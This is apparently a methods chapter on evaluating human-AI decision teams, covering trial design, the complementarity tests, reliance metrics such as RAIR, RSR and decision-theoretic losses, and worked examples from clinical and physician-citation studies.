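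An answer-first design also gives the team two attempts at each item. If the human-alone group gets only one, part of the team's gain may come from the second attempt. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who discussed the decision with ChatGPT or another person stated a preference beforehand, while the control group decided straight away. A difference from the control group could have come from the advice or from stating a preference. Having the control group also answer twice, without advice in between, fixes this.

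Showing the AI's answer at once is closer to how many tools work, and it lets the answer anchor users as it would in everyday use. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), teams were less accurate than people alone on the items the AI got wrong, which the paper attributes to anchoring. But with this design, a correct final answer doesn't show whether the user needed the AI.

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical decisions, participants could answer before the AI's recommendation appeared. When the recommendation was right, participants gave 88 of their 132 correct answers before seeing it. One participant described the recommendation as mostly "confirming what I planned already".

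If both questions matter, researchers can randomly assign users either to answer alone before using the AI tool or to use it straight away. A difference in final accuracy between the two groups would show that answering first had changed the result. The chatbot data that Riedl and Weidmann analysed include both sequences, but they show who switched answers only among people who answered alone first.

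### The same people or different people

If the same people work both with and without the AI, their differences in skill largely cancel out, so the trial needs fewer participants. Each participant needs different items in the two conditions, because they would otherwise remember their earlier answers. Researchers should rotate the items so that each appears equally often with and without the AI.

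When the same people work both alone and with AI, their work in one condition can affect their performance in the next, which is called carry-over. In Riedl and Weidmann's main data, people always worked alone first, so practice could have looked like a benefit of the AI, and fatigue could have hidden a real one. Riedl and Weidmann checked this with 3,056 answers from another group, which let them estimate learning and fatigue separately. The result held, and the main analysis had, if anything, slightly understated the benefit.

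When each person works both with and without the AI, it is safer to randomize which comes first. Carry-over from the first condition to the second may then show up as a difference in benefit between people who started with the AI and people who started without it. Randomizing doesn't remove the carry-over, because someone who has just worked with an AI may copy its method when working alone, while the reverse can't happen. Researchers can then use only each person's first condition, which means comparing different people. In trials where people use an algorithm repeatedly, carry-over is part of what researchers want to measure, and *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends designs for measuring it.

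Assigning different people to each arm avoids carry-over, but it takes more people and can't show whether a given person does better with the AI. People with the AI may also pass on what it told them to those without it. If that is likely, researchers should randomise whole offices or classes.

A trial can also randomise tasks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had software developers list tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others declined to take part, and METR thinks this was partly because it had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore tended to miss the tasks and people that AI was likely to help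 most, and METR considers its estimate of the speed-up unreliable and probably too low.

Developers would hold back fewer tasks if the study randomised developers instead of tasks, but METR expects that even more of them would then refuse to join. A forum post, *cyborg uplift studies*, proposes comparing people who use one model with people who use its successor. This can show whether the newer model helps its users more, but not whether people using either model do better than people working alone.

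Whatever unit is randomized, the main analysis should compare the groups as originally assigned, including people who didn't follow their assignment. Dropping people who secretly used AI, or who had it and ignored it, can make the groups differ in motivation or skill.

### Realistic tasks and a realistic error rate

Researchers often replace the real task with a proxy task that is quicker to run. For example, they ask people to predict what an AI will decide instead of asking them to make a decision with its help. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) tested this practice in *Proxy tasks and subjective measures can be misleading in evaluating explainable AI systems*. Results on the proxy task did not predict results on actual decisions, and people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed.

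Later evidence supports both points. In the charity experiment, people preferred the AI's advice to another person's, but neither kind changed how they divided the money. Vaccaro and colleagues describe three experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy but different tasks. In two of them, the AI was right 73% of the time. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which is better than either alone. A proxy task can therefore produce a result in the opposite direction from the real task.

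The AI should also make mistakes about as often as it will in use. Researchers sometimes add extra AI errors to see how users handle them, and this distorts the overall score. Riedl and Weidmann reanalysed data that Bansal and colleagues had published in 2021, in which people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews. With its help, people gained 11.3 points on the items it got right and lost 13.2 on those it got wrong. The overall gain was

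$$0.84 \times 11.3 - 0.16 \times 13.2 \approx 7.4 \text{ points}.$$

If the AI had been wrong on half the items and users had behaved the same way, the result would have been a loss of about one point, though users would probably trust such an AI less. Researchers who need extra errors should report accuracy separately for the items the AI gets right and wrong, then weight the two by the error rate they expect in use. This weighting doesn't correct for changes in trust, so at least some users should see the AI at its normal error rate.

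Researchers can easily control a simulated AI's errors because they script its answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, found that about a third of the studies used a simulated AI. But scripted errors can fall on different items from a real model's errors, and the previous section showed how much a joint gain depends on which items each side gets wrong.

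### What counts as a correct answer

Wrong labels usually make differences look smaller. If a random 10% of the labels on yes-or-no items are wrong, a true difference of five points between the arms shrinks to four. Labels that are wrong in a pattern do more harm. For example, if the experts who set the ground truth had already seen the AI's answers, the AI and the users who follow it will score too well. In some fields, the correct answer is known for only some cases. In bail decisions, nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

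When people grade essays, reports or code, they shouldn't know which arm produced the work. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends removing identifying details, shuffling the order and checking that graders agree.

A single accuracy score also treats all errors alike. In Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* for the meta-analysis, one reviewer objected that people often supervise AI to catch rare but serious failures, which hardly affect an average. In response, Vaccaro and colleagues suggested weighting each kind of error by the harm it is expected to cause. Researchers should set these weights before seeing the results, since almost any team can come out ahead under some weights.

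### Who takes part, and what is at stake

Crowdworkers, who do short online tasks for pay, are cheap and easy to recruit, so a trial can have hundreds of them. Practitioners, however, know the work and have established habits. If crowdworkers stand in for doctors, the human-alone score will probably be too low, which makes augmentation look large. There will probably also be too little opportunity to correct the AI, so complementarity will look out of reach. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy between types of participant, but the studies they compared also differed in task and design, so this result doesn't show that crowdworkers can replace practitioners on a particular task.

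Incentives matter because participants on flat pay can finish fastest by accepting everything the AI suggests. This may show up as very short response times and near-total agreement with the AI, including on its obvious errors. Paying for correct answers helps, but it doesn't remove the AI's influence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) includes an experiment with 831 people that varied both the AI advice and the stakes. People with advice were less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and accuracy earned a reward. A trial that forces everyone to answer would miss this effect, so participants should be able to decline if users can do so in real work.

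### Treating users and items as samples

Most trials try to learn about more users than they recruit and more items than they include. If $U$ users each answer the same $I$ items, the uncertainty in the average gain has roughly three parts:

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{users}}}{U} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{U I}.$$

The first part reflects how much the gain varies between users, the second how much it varies between items, and the third all other variation, including randomness in the AI's output. Recruiting more users does not reduce the second part.

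Bansal's data cover 1,621 people and three tasks, one of which consisted of 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On those questions, people working with the AI scored 69.3%, compared with 65.0% for the AI alone and 58.2% for people alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample of those the test could have used, the team's lead over the AI was 4.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.1 to 9.9, so it may not hold for other LSAT questions. The team's leads on the two review tasks, which had 50 items each, did hold up.

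A mixed-effects model can account for some people being better than others and some questions being harder. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), a study of assistants that look up documents before answering, used one with a separate term for each participant and each question. But the model can't make up for having too few participants. *Confirmation bias* (2025) planned such an analysis in advance for its main comparison but had only ten people working without AI. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average of ten people extends about 11 points either way.

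### The penalty for comparing with the better of two

A test of complementarity that uses the higher of two observed scores as its baseline has a built-in bias. Suppose the person and the AI would both get 70% right in the long run. On 100 items, chance gives each score a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or 4.6 points. If the two scores vary independently, the higher one averages

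$$70 + \frac{4.58}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 72.6.$$

If a person and an AI each have a true score of 70% on a 100-item test, a team that is exactly as good will also average 70%, but it will look 2.6 points worse on average than whichever of the two scored higher. This bias is 5.2 points with 25 items and 1.3 with 400. It is smaller if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same items. With the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues found, it would be about 2.0 points on 100 items. The bias almost disappears if one is clearly better than the other, falling to about 0.1 points with true scores of 70% and 80%.

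One remedy is to run a pilot to find out whether the human or the AI does better alone, and then compare the team with the better one on new items. Another is to compare the team with each separately, and claim complementarity only if it clearly beats both. Vaccaro and colleagues used the better observed average as their baseline, so their estimates of synergy are probably a little too low where the human and the AI performed similarly.

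The inventory study also compared its team with the higher of two observed averages. This choice biases the comparison against the team, so the bias can't explain the team's lead of 0.534 to 0.484. The small number of inventory problems is a bigger concern. The study calculated its uncertainty by resampling participants while keeping the three problems fixed, so the p-value of 0.0001 applies only to those problems.

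### How many users a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75%, with different people in the two arms. They want an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. If every decision were independent, each arm would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250 \text{ decisions}.$$

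But decisions by the same user aren't independent, because some users are better than others. If each user makes $m$ decisions and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the required number of decisions grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With 20 decisions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,430 decisions, or 122 users.

Giving each user more items reduces the number of users needed, but only up to a point. With 100 items per user, each arm still needs 75 users, and no number of items would bring that below 63. The calculation leaves out variation between items, so it is better to draw each user's 20 items from a large pool than to give everyone the same 20.

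Many trials are smaller than the example, which needs 244 users across two arms. The 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, which raises the example's total to 414 users, or 207 per arm. It advises planning for about four times the sample to test whether the effect differs between groups, such as novices and experts.

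### Preregistration and reporting guidelines

Researchers could make many of these choices after seeing the data, to get a flattering result. They might drop inattentive users only when doing so helps, or try several prompts for the AI alone and report the weakest result. To prevent this, they can preregister the trial by filing a dated public plan before they collect data. The plan for a complementarity test should name the main outcome, the model version and prompts, the rules for excluding users, the sample size, and the method of comparing the team with the better of the user alone and the AI alone. Researchers can still depart from the plan if they report what they changed and why.

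Medicine has the most developed reporting rules. The current general guideline for randomised trials is the one by Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*. Its extension for AI, CONSORT-AI, dates from 2020 and builds on the 2010 version, as *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* explains, so researchers currently have to combine the two. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes how the AI guidelines divide the work:

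| Guideline | When it applies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Trial protocol | The planned system, the workflow, and how inputs and outputs are handled |
| DECIDE-AI | Early use in live clinical care | Safety and human factors, before larger studies |
| CONSORT-AI | Report of the finished trial | How people and AI interacted, the skills users needed, and an analysis of errors |

These rules cover how to describe a trial, so a two-arm trial that never measures the AI alone can still follow them. Outside medicine, *Principles and Guidelines* covers more of the design, including control groups, pinned versions and blinded grading. Nobody has yet tested this proposal in practice, and it acknowledges that some teams will find following all 33 recommendations demanding.

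## Measuring whether users rely on the AI in the right cases

A trial with all three arms shows whether a team beat the AI, but not why. To learn why, researchers need to use an answer-first design and examine the individual items on which users followed or overruled the AI.

### Eight patterns and two tests

On each item, the user's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) calls them reliance patterns. In the table, three letters show whether the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, in that order, are right (R) or wrong (W).

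| Pattern | What happened | Team against person alone | Team against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| WWW | Both were wrong, and the final answer was too | same | same |
| WWR | Both were wrong, but the user then found the right answer | gain | gain |
| WRW | The user stayed wrong despite correct advice | same | loss |
| WRR | The user accepted correct advice | gain | same |
| RWW | The user gave up a right answer after wrong advice | loss | same |
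| RWR | The user kept a right answer against wrong advice | same | gain |
| RRW | Both were right, but the user then changed to a wrong answer | loss | loss |
| RRR | Both were right, and the final answer was too | same | same |

Campagner and colleagues' own labels can be confusing. For example, they call WRR "beneficial over-reliance", although users should accept correct advice.

Write $n$ for the number of items with a given pattern. The team's correct answers are the patterns that end in R, and the AI's are those with R in the middle. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

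$$\text{team} - \text{AI} = (n_{\text{WWR}} + n_{\text{RWR}}) - (n_{\text{WRW}} + n_{\text{RRW}}).$$

The first bracket counts the AI errors that the team corrected, and the second counts the cases that the AI got right but the team got wrong. The team beats the AI exactly when the first number is larger. The second number includes cases where a user kept their own wrong answer instead of adopting the AI's correct one.

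The same subtraction gives the test against the person alone:

$$\text{team} - \text{person} = (n_{\text{WWR}} + n_{\text{WRR}}) - (n_{\text{RWW}} + n_{\text{RRW}}).$$

Here the team must correct more errors in the person's answers than it introduces. Complementarity requires passing both tests.

Users seldom change their answer when the AI agrees with it. If they never do, WWR and RRW are both zero, and the tests become $n_{\text{RWR}} > n_{\text{WRW}}$ and $n_{\text{WRR}} > n_{\text{RWW}}$. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction. If we know whether the person or the AI is more accurate alone, we need to check only one condition. For instance, when the AI is more accurate, any team that beats the AI also beats the person.

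### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues counted the patterns in seven earlier studies. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then gave a final one. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Study | Person alone | AI alone | Team | AI errors put right / correct AI answers spoiled | Person's errors put right / right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
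| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 / 249 | 47 / 32 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 / 102 | 72 / 12 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 / 702 | 380 / 128 |
| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 / 360 | 187 / 71 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 / 25 | 48 / 21 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 / 360 | 226 / 156 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 / 424 | 1,072 / 713 |

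Clinicians did better with the AI in all seven studies, but they outperformed the AI alone only in the last three. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from 288 decisions about 12 images. In the colorectal study, clinicians gave 359 more correct answers with the AI than without it. A net 72 of those came from cases where the clinician and the AI had first agreed, so a second look at the video may explain part of the gain.

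In the four studies where the team did worse than the AI, the AI was 3 to 11 points more accurate than the clinicians. In the other three, the clinicians were slightly better than the AI. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a much stronger AI discourages people from correcting it.

The counts fit underuse of the AI better than deference to it. Clinicians in those four studies lost far more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they accepted its answer only 16% to 41% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 85% to 91% of the time, which would have been much less common if they had been deferring to it.

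A stronger AI also makes the test harder to pass, simply because users have more correct answers to wrongly reject and fewer errors to correct. In the study of bleeding risk, the AI was right and the clinician wrong in 1,025 decisions, while the reverse was true in 485. Clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 376 of the 1,025. They would have had to accept it in 664 (65%) to match the AI's accuracy, with everything else unchanged.

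There may still be a dominance trap. In all seven studies, clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, so the counts can't show whether people think less carefully when a strong AI answers first. The studies also differed in task, clinicians and AI, and all four studies in which the team fell short used a simulated AI. A proper test would vary the AI's accuracy on a single task.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

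Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates in 2023 that summarise the cases where either the user or the AI was right, but not both. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of items on which the user switched to the AI's answer, among those where the user was first wrong and the AI right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share on which the user kept the right answer, among those where the user was first right and the AI wrong:

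$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{n_{\text{WRR}}}{n_{\text{WRR}} + n_{\text{WRW}}}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{n_{\text{RWR}}}{n_{\text{RWR}} + n_{\text{RWW}}}.$$

Neither rate alone shows whether a user relies on the AI in the right cases. A user who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. A user who switches at random in 70% of disagreements has a RAIR of 70% and an RSR of 30%, which also add up to 100%. A total above 100% therefore shows that the user has some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the knee MRI study, RAIR was 16% and RSR 91%, a total of 107%, so the radiologists were barely more selective than chance. On spinal X-rays, the rates were 81% and 90%, a total of 171%.

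A change to an AI tool that raises one rate can lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance (RAIR) and lowered relative self-reliance (RSR).

Merging the two rates into one score can hide this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without written explanations, and the explanations raised people's overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI did not measurably depend on whether the AI was right. When an AI is right more than half the time, people can raise their score just by following it more often.

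RAIR and RSR also connect to the opportunity $\Omega$ (only the person is right) and the risk $R$ (only the AI is right), which researchers can measure before a trial. If users never change an answer that they share with the AI, then

$$\text{team accuracy} - \text{AI accuracy} = \Omega \times \text{RSR} - R \times (1 - \text{RAIR}).$$

Therefore, no fixed pair of rates is good enough everywhere. A team with a RAIR and an RSR of 65% each does better than the AI if opportunity and risk are equal, but worse than the AI if the risk is three times the opportunity.

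### Physicians reading an AI's citations

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that searches medical texts and answers with a language model that cites the passages it used. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question, they saw CORA's answer and the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own.

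Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they had been wrong and CORA right, a RAIR of 64.3%. They kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA wrong, an RSR of 64.6%. Chanda and colleagues classify this as appropriate reliance because both rates are above 50%.

They also note that the physicians did not exceed CORA's own accuracy, and the reported counts show that the physicians fell short of it. The physicians' first answers were right in 521 cases, and CORA was right in 473 of those and wrong in 48. CORA alone was right in another 171, so it was right in 644 of 736 cases, or 87.5%. The figures for the 192 questions that three physicians each rated imply the same percentage.

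The team was 11.8 points better than the physicians alone but 4.9 points worse than CORA alone, which is augmentation without complementarity. The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's errors but gave a wrong final answer in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67 cases they kept their own wrong answer despite correct advice, and in the other six they abandoned a correct answer that CORA had also given. To beat CORA with everything else unchanged, they would have had to accept its answer in at least 147 of the 171 cases where they were initially wrong and CORA was right, a RAIR of 86%.

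Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician first wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed supportive, physicians switched to 77% of CORA's right answers, but also to 65% of its wrong ones. The overall RSR of 64.6% doesn't show this, because it averages a group that nearly always resisted wrong advice with one that usually followed it.

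We can't conclude that the citations caused the difference. Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations, and physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have been more inclined to think the citations supported it. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answer without citations. No group reconsidered without CORA either, so some of the overall improvement may come from having a second try.

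The estimate of RSR is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 51% to 78%. This problem gets worse as AI improves, because researchers can measure whether users resist bad advice only when the AI is wrong. In this study, 6.5% of decisions counted towards RSR. At that rate, researchers would need about 1,500 decisions to observe 100 such cases.

### Separating bad luck from bad judgment

RAIR and RSR score each decision by how it turned out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this can count bad luck as bad judgment. If a tool is right 95% of the time in a certain kind of case and the user has no reason to doubt it, following it is sensible. But when the tool turns out to be wrong, these measures count the decision as overreliance.

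They add that the usual definition can produce contradictory diagnoses. If a team does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person would have done better by always following the AI, which suggests underreliance. But most of the team's errors may have come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests overreliance.

Guo and colleagues instead compare users with an ideal decision-maker, who chooses between the person's answer and the AI's. This decision-maker sees the same information as the user and knows how often each source is right in such cases, but doesn't know the outcome. The comparison uses four scores:

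- **Baseline** ($S_{\text{base}}$): the score from always following the same source, whichever is better overall.
- **Benchmark** ($S_{\text{best}}$): the ideal decision-maker's expected score when choosing case by case.
- **Benchmark at the user's reliance level** ($S_{\text{same}}$): the ideal decision-maker's expected score when required to follow the AI in as many disagreements as the user did.
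- **Actual performance** ($S_{\text{user}}$): the user's own score.

The distance from baseline to benchmark is the most that anyone could expect to gain by choosing well. Guo and colleagues divide the user's shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of that distance:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{same}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{user}}}{S_{\text{best}} - S_{\text{base}}}.$$

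Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a user and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, so that one of them is right each time. Sixty are routine cases, where the AI is right 80% of the time, and 40 are unusual cases, where it is right 30% of the time. The user can tell the two kinds apart. Always following the AI gives a baseline of 48 + 12 = 60 correct answers. Following the AI on routine cases and the user's own answer on unusual ones gives a benchmark of 48 + 28 = 76, which is 16 more than the baseline.

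| How the user decides | AI followed | Correct | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on routine cases only | 60 | 76 | 0% | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| Always follows the AI | 100 | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Follows the AI on all routine and 30 unusual cases | 90 | 64 | 75% | 0% | 95% | 17.5% |
| Follows the AI on a random 60 cases | 60 | 52 | 0% | 150% | 60% | 40% |

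The user who follows the AI on a random 60% of cases relies on it as often as the ideal decision-maker, but not always in the right cases. This user gets 52 right, eight fewer than by always following the AI. The discrimination loss is above 100% because the user scores below the baseline.

This user needs to learn which cases are routine, so telling them to trust the AI more or less would not fix the problem. By contrast, the user who follows the AI on 90 cases already makes the best choices possible at that level of reliance, and only needs to follow it less often.

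Even the best user here gets 24 answers wrong. In hindsight, 12 of those errors count as overreliance on routine cases where the AI happened to be wrong, and 12 count as underreliance on unusual cases where it happened to be right. The best possible RAIR and RSR in this example are 80% and 70%, although Chanda and colleagues write that well-calibrated reliance would push both towards 100%. Better judgment can't raise the score further without new information about the cases.

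In 219 of the physicians' cases, either the physician or CORA was right, but not both. The physicians got 141 of these right, and always following CORA would have given 171. Following CORA only when a citation seemed supportive would have given 146, because CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 disagreements without apparent support. The impression of support was informative, but its absence was not enough reason on its own to overrule CORA.

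### What the framework found in three experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. No way of presenting the AI's advice could have produced much complementarity, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying it.

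The second was Bansal and colleagues' LSAT experiment, in which the team did beat the AI but realised only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues also found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this accounted for little of the loss. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

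In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own prediction before seeing it. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the rate at which people followed the AI closer to the ideal, without helping them recognize when it was wrong.

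The framework's weak point is estimating the benchmark. Researchers have to know how often each source is right given everything the user can see, but when items are long texts, each one may be unique, leaving no repeated cases to estimate from. If researchers treat the observed outcome as the only one possible, they give the ideal decision-maker the hindsight they wanted to avoid and overestimate the possible gain. Guo and colleagues used this approach for their main results, as an upper bound. They repeated the analysis with a lower bound, which they calculated by grouping similar items and checking the estimates on held-out data, and report that their conclusions held.

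The framework also assumes that the final answer is either the person's or the AI's, so it doesn't cover a user who chooses a price between the two estimates or finds a new answer. Discrimination loss doesn't show whether a user misjudged the AI's chance of being right or their own. The framework defines the two losses separately, but a change meant to reduce one will probably affect the other.

### How much information each side adds

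Comparison with an ideal decision-maker can also show how much the person and the AI have to offer each other. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure the value that new information would add to decisions someone already makes. If $D$ stands for those decisions and $V$ for the new information, the added value is

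$$S(D, V) - S(D),$$

where each $S$ is the best expected score that an ideal decision-maker could reach with that information. To estimate it, researchers train one model to predict the correct answer from the decisions alone, and another to predict it from the decisions and the new information. They let each model's predictions determine the best choice, then compare the average scores. The calculation works in both directions, so it can show what the AI adds to the person's decisions and what the person adds to the AI's.

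Information has value in this sense only if it could change a decision. In one of the paper's examples, you lose 100 points if you get caught in the rain without an umbrella and 50 if you carry one on a dry day, so taking an umbrella is better whenever the chance of rain is above one third. A forecast that raises your estimate of that chance from 40% to 60% is informative about the weather, but its value is zero because taking the umbrella is better either way.

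The physicians' disagreements with CORA were similar. CORA was right 87.5% of the time overall, but only 78% of the time when it disagreed with a physician and one of the two was right. A physician's disagreement was therefore a sign that CORA might be wrong, but it was still better to go with CORA. By this crude calculation, which ignores the content of the questions, the physicians' answers added no value to CORA's, even though the physicians were right in 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Making use of those 48 cases would require further information to identify them, such as the type of question or the physician's confidence.

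Guo and colleagues tested the measure in an online experiment. People improved more with the AI when its predictions contained more information that their own decisions lacked. They also improved more with an explanation that highlighted such information than with a standard one. Both improvements are relative to people working alone, so they concern augmentation.

The measure also explains why a better AI doesn't always help its user more. As *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes, higher benchmark scores show that a model's answers are more useful on their own, but how much the model helps a person depends on what the two know jointly. Users may also misread the advice or give it too much or too little weight, and then they gain less than the calculated maximum.

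### Agreement, weight of advice and trust

Many studies use simpler measures, which show how much the AI influenced users but not whether that influence was good. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, which reviews 22 studies, lists several of these measures.

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's. It can be high even if the AI had no influence, since an accurate user and an accurate AI will often agree anyway. For example, CORA and the physicians gave the same right answer in 64% of cases before the physicians saw any advice. The switch rate avoids this problem by measuring how often users adopt the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. But it treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one.

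For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

Suppose someone values a house at $250,000, sees an AI estimate of $200,000 and settles on $220,000. They have moved $30,000 of the $50,000 towards the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.6. The change made their estimate more accurate if the house sold for $210,000 and less accurate if it sold for $260,000, but the weight is 0.6 in both cases. The measure is undefined when the person's first estimate equals the AI's. The review prints the fraction upside down, so researchers shouldn't copy its version.

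Trust questionnaires measure how reliable or helpful users find the AI. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. People who want to save time or reduce their workload may rely on a system they don't fully trust.

How much people say they rely on an AI is only loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between the two was 0.425, so questionnaire answers explained about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less. A fall in reported reliance may therefore accompany more careful checking, and a product team that tracks only trust ratings could mistake that fall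 for failure.

### How base rates distort the scores

Some reliance scores change when the AI's accuracy changes, even if users behave as before. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* gives a formula for overreliance that divides the number of right answers users gave up for the AI's wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. Suppose a user follows the AI at random in half of 100 disagreements on yes-or-no questions. If the AI is right in 80 of them, the user accepts 10 wrong answers and the overreliance score is 10%. If the AI is right in only 50, the score is 25%. RAIR and RSR are both 50% either way, because RAIR covers only disagreements where the AI was right and RSR covers only those where it was wrong.

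RAIR and RSR can still depend on which answers are common. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) asked 46 people to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. Each person worked with two AI models, one trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease and the other mostly on dengue cases. The researchers chose the examples so that each model was right exactly half the time.

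With the balanced model, RAIR averaged 0.55 and RSR 0.58. With the model trained mostly on dengue, RAIR fell to 0.12 and RSR rose to 0.75. The two models were equally accurate on the examples people saw, so a difference in accuracy can't explain the change.

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some people noticed the second model's systematic errors and stopped relying on it. But the instructions had also described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe, which gave people good reason to reject a diagnosis of dengue. If someone first chose another disease and then rejected the AI's correct diagnosis of dengue, their RAIR fell. Reporting the rates separately for each diagnosis the AI gave would show how much of the low RAIR came from these rejections.

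## Testing systems that divide the work between person and AI

When people see an AI's answer and decide for themselves whether to use it, they often follow it in the wrong cases. Designers can reduce the effect of these mistakes by building the division of work into the system. The system can assign each item to the person or the AI, remove some of the options, tailor its advice to what the person already knows, or collect the person's and the AI's answers separately and combine them.

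These systems still have to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. They also have settings, such as how confident the AI must be before it handles an item by itself. If researchers try many settings and report the best score, they tend to overstate the benefit, because the best score is partly luck. They should choose the setting on one group of items and test it on another.

### Routing by confidence

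Under the simplest routing rule, the AI handles every item on which its confidence is above a threshold, and a person handles the rest. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a study from Google DeepMind, tested this rule on the task of judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. Their AI searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%.

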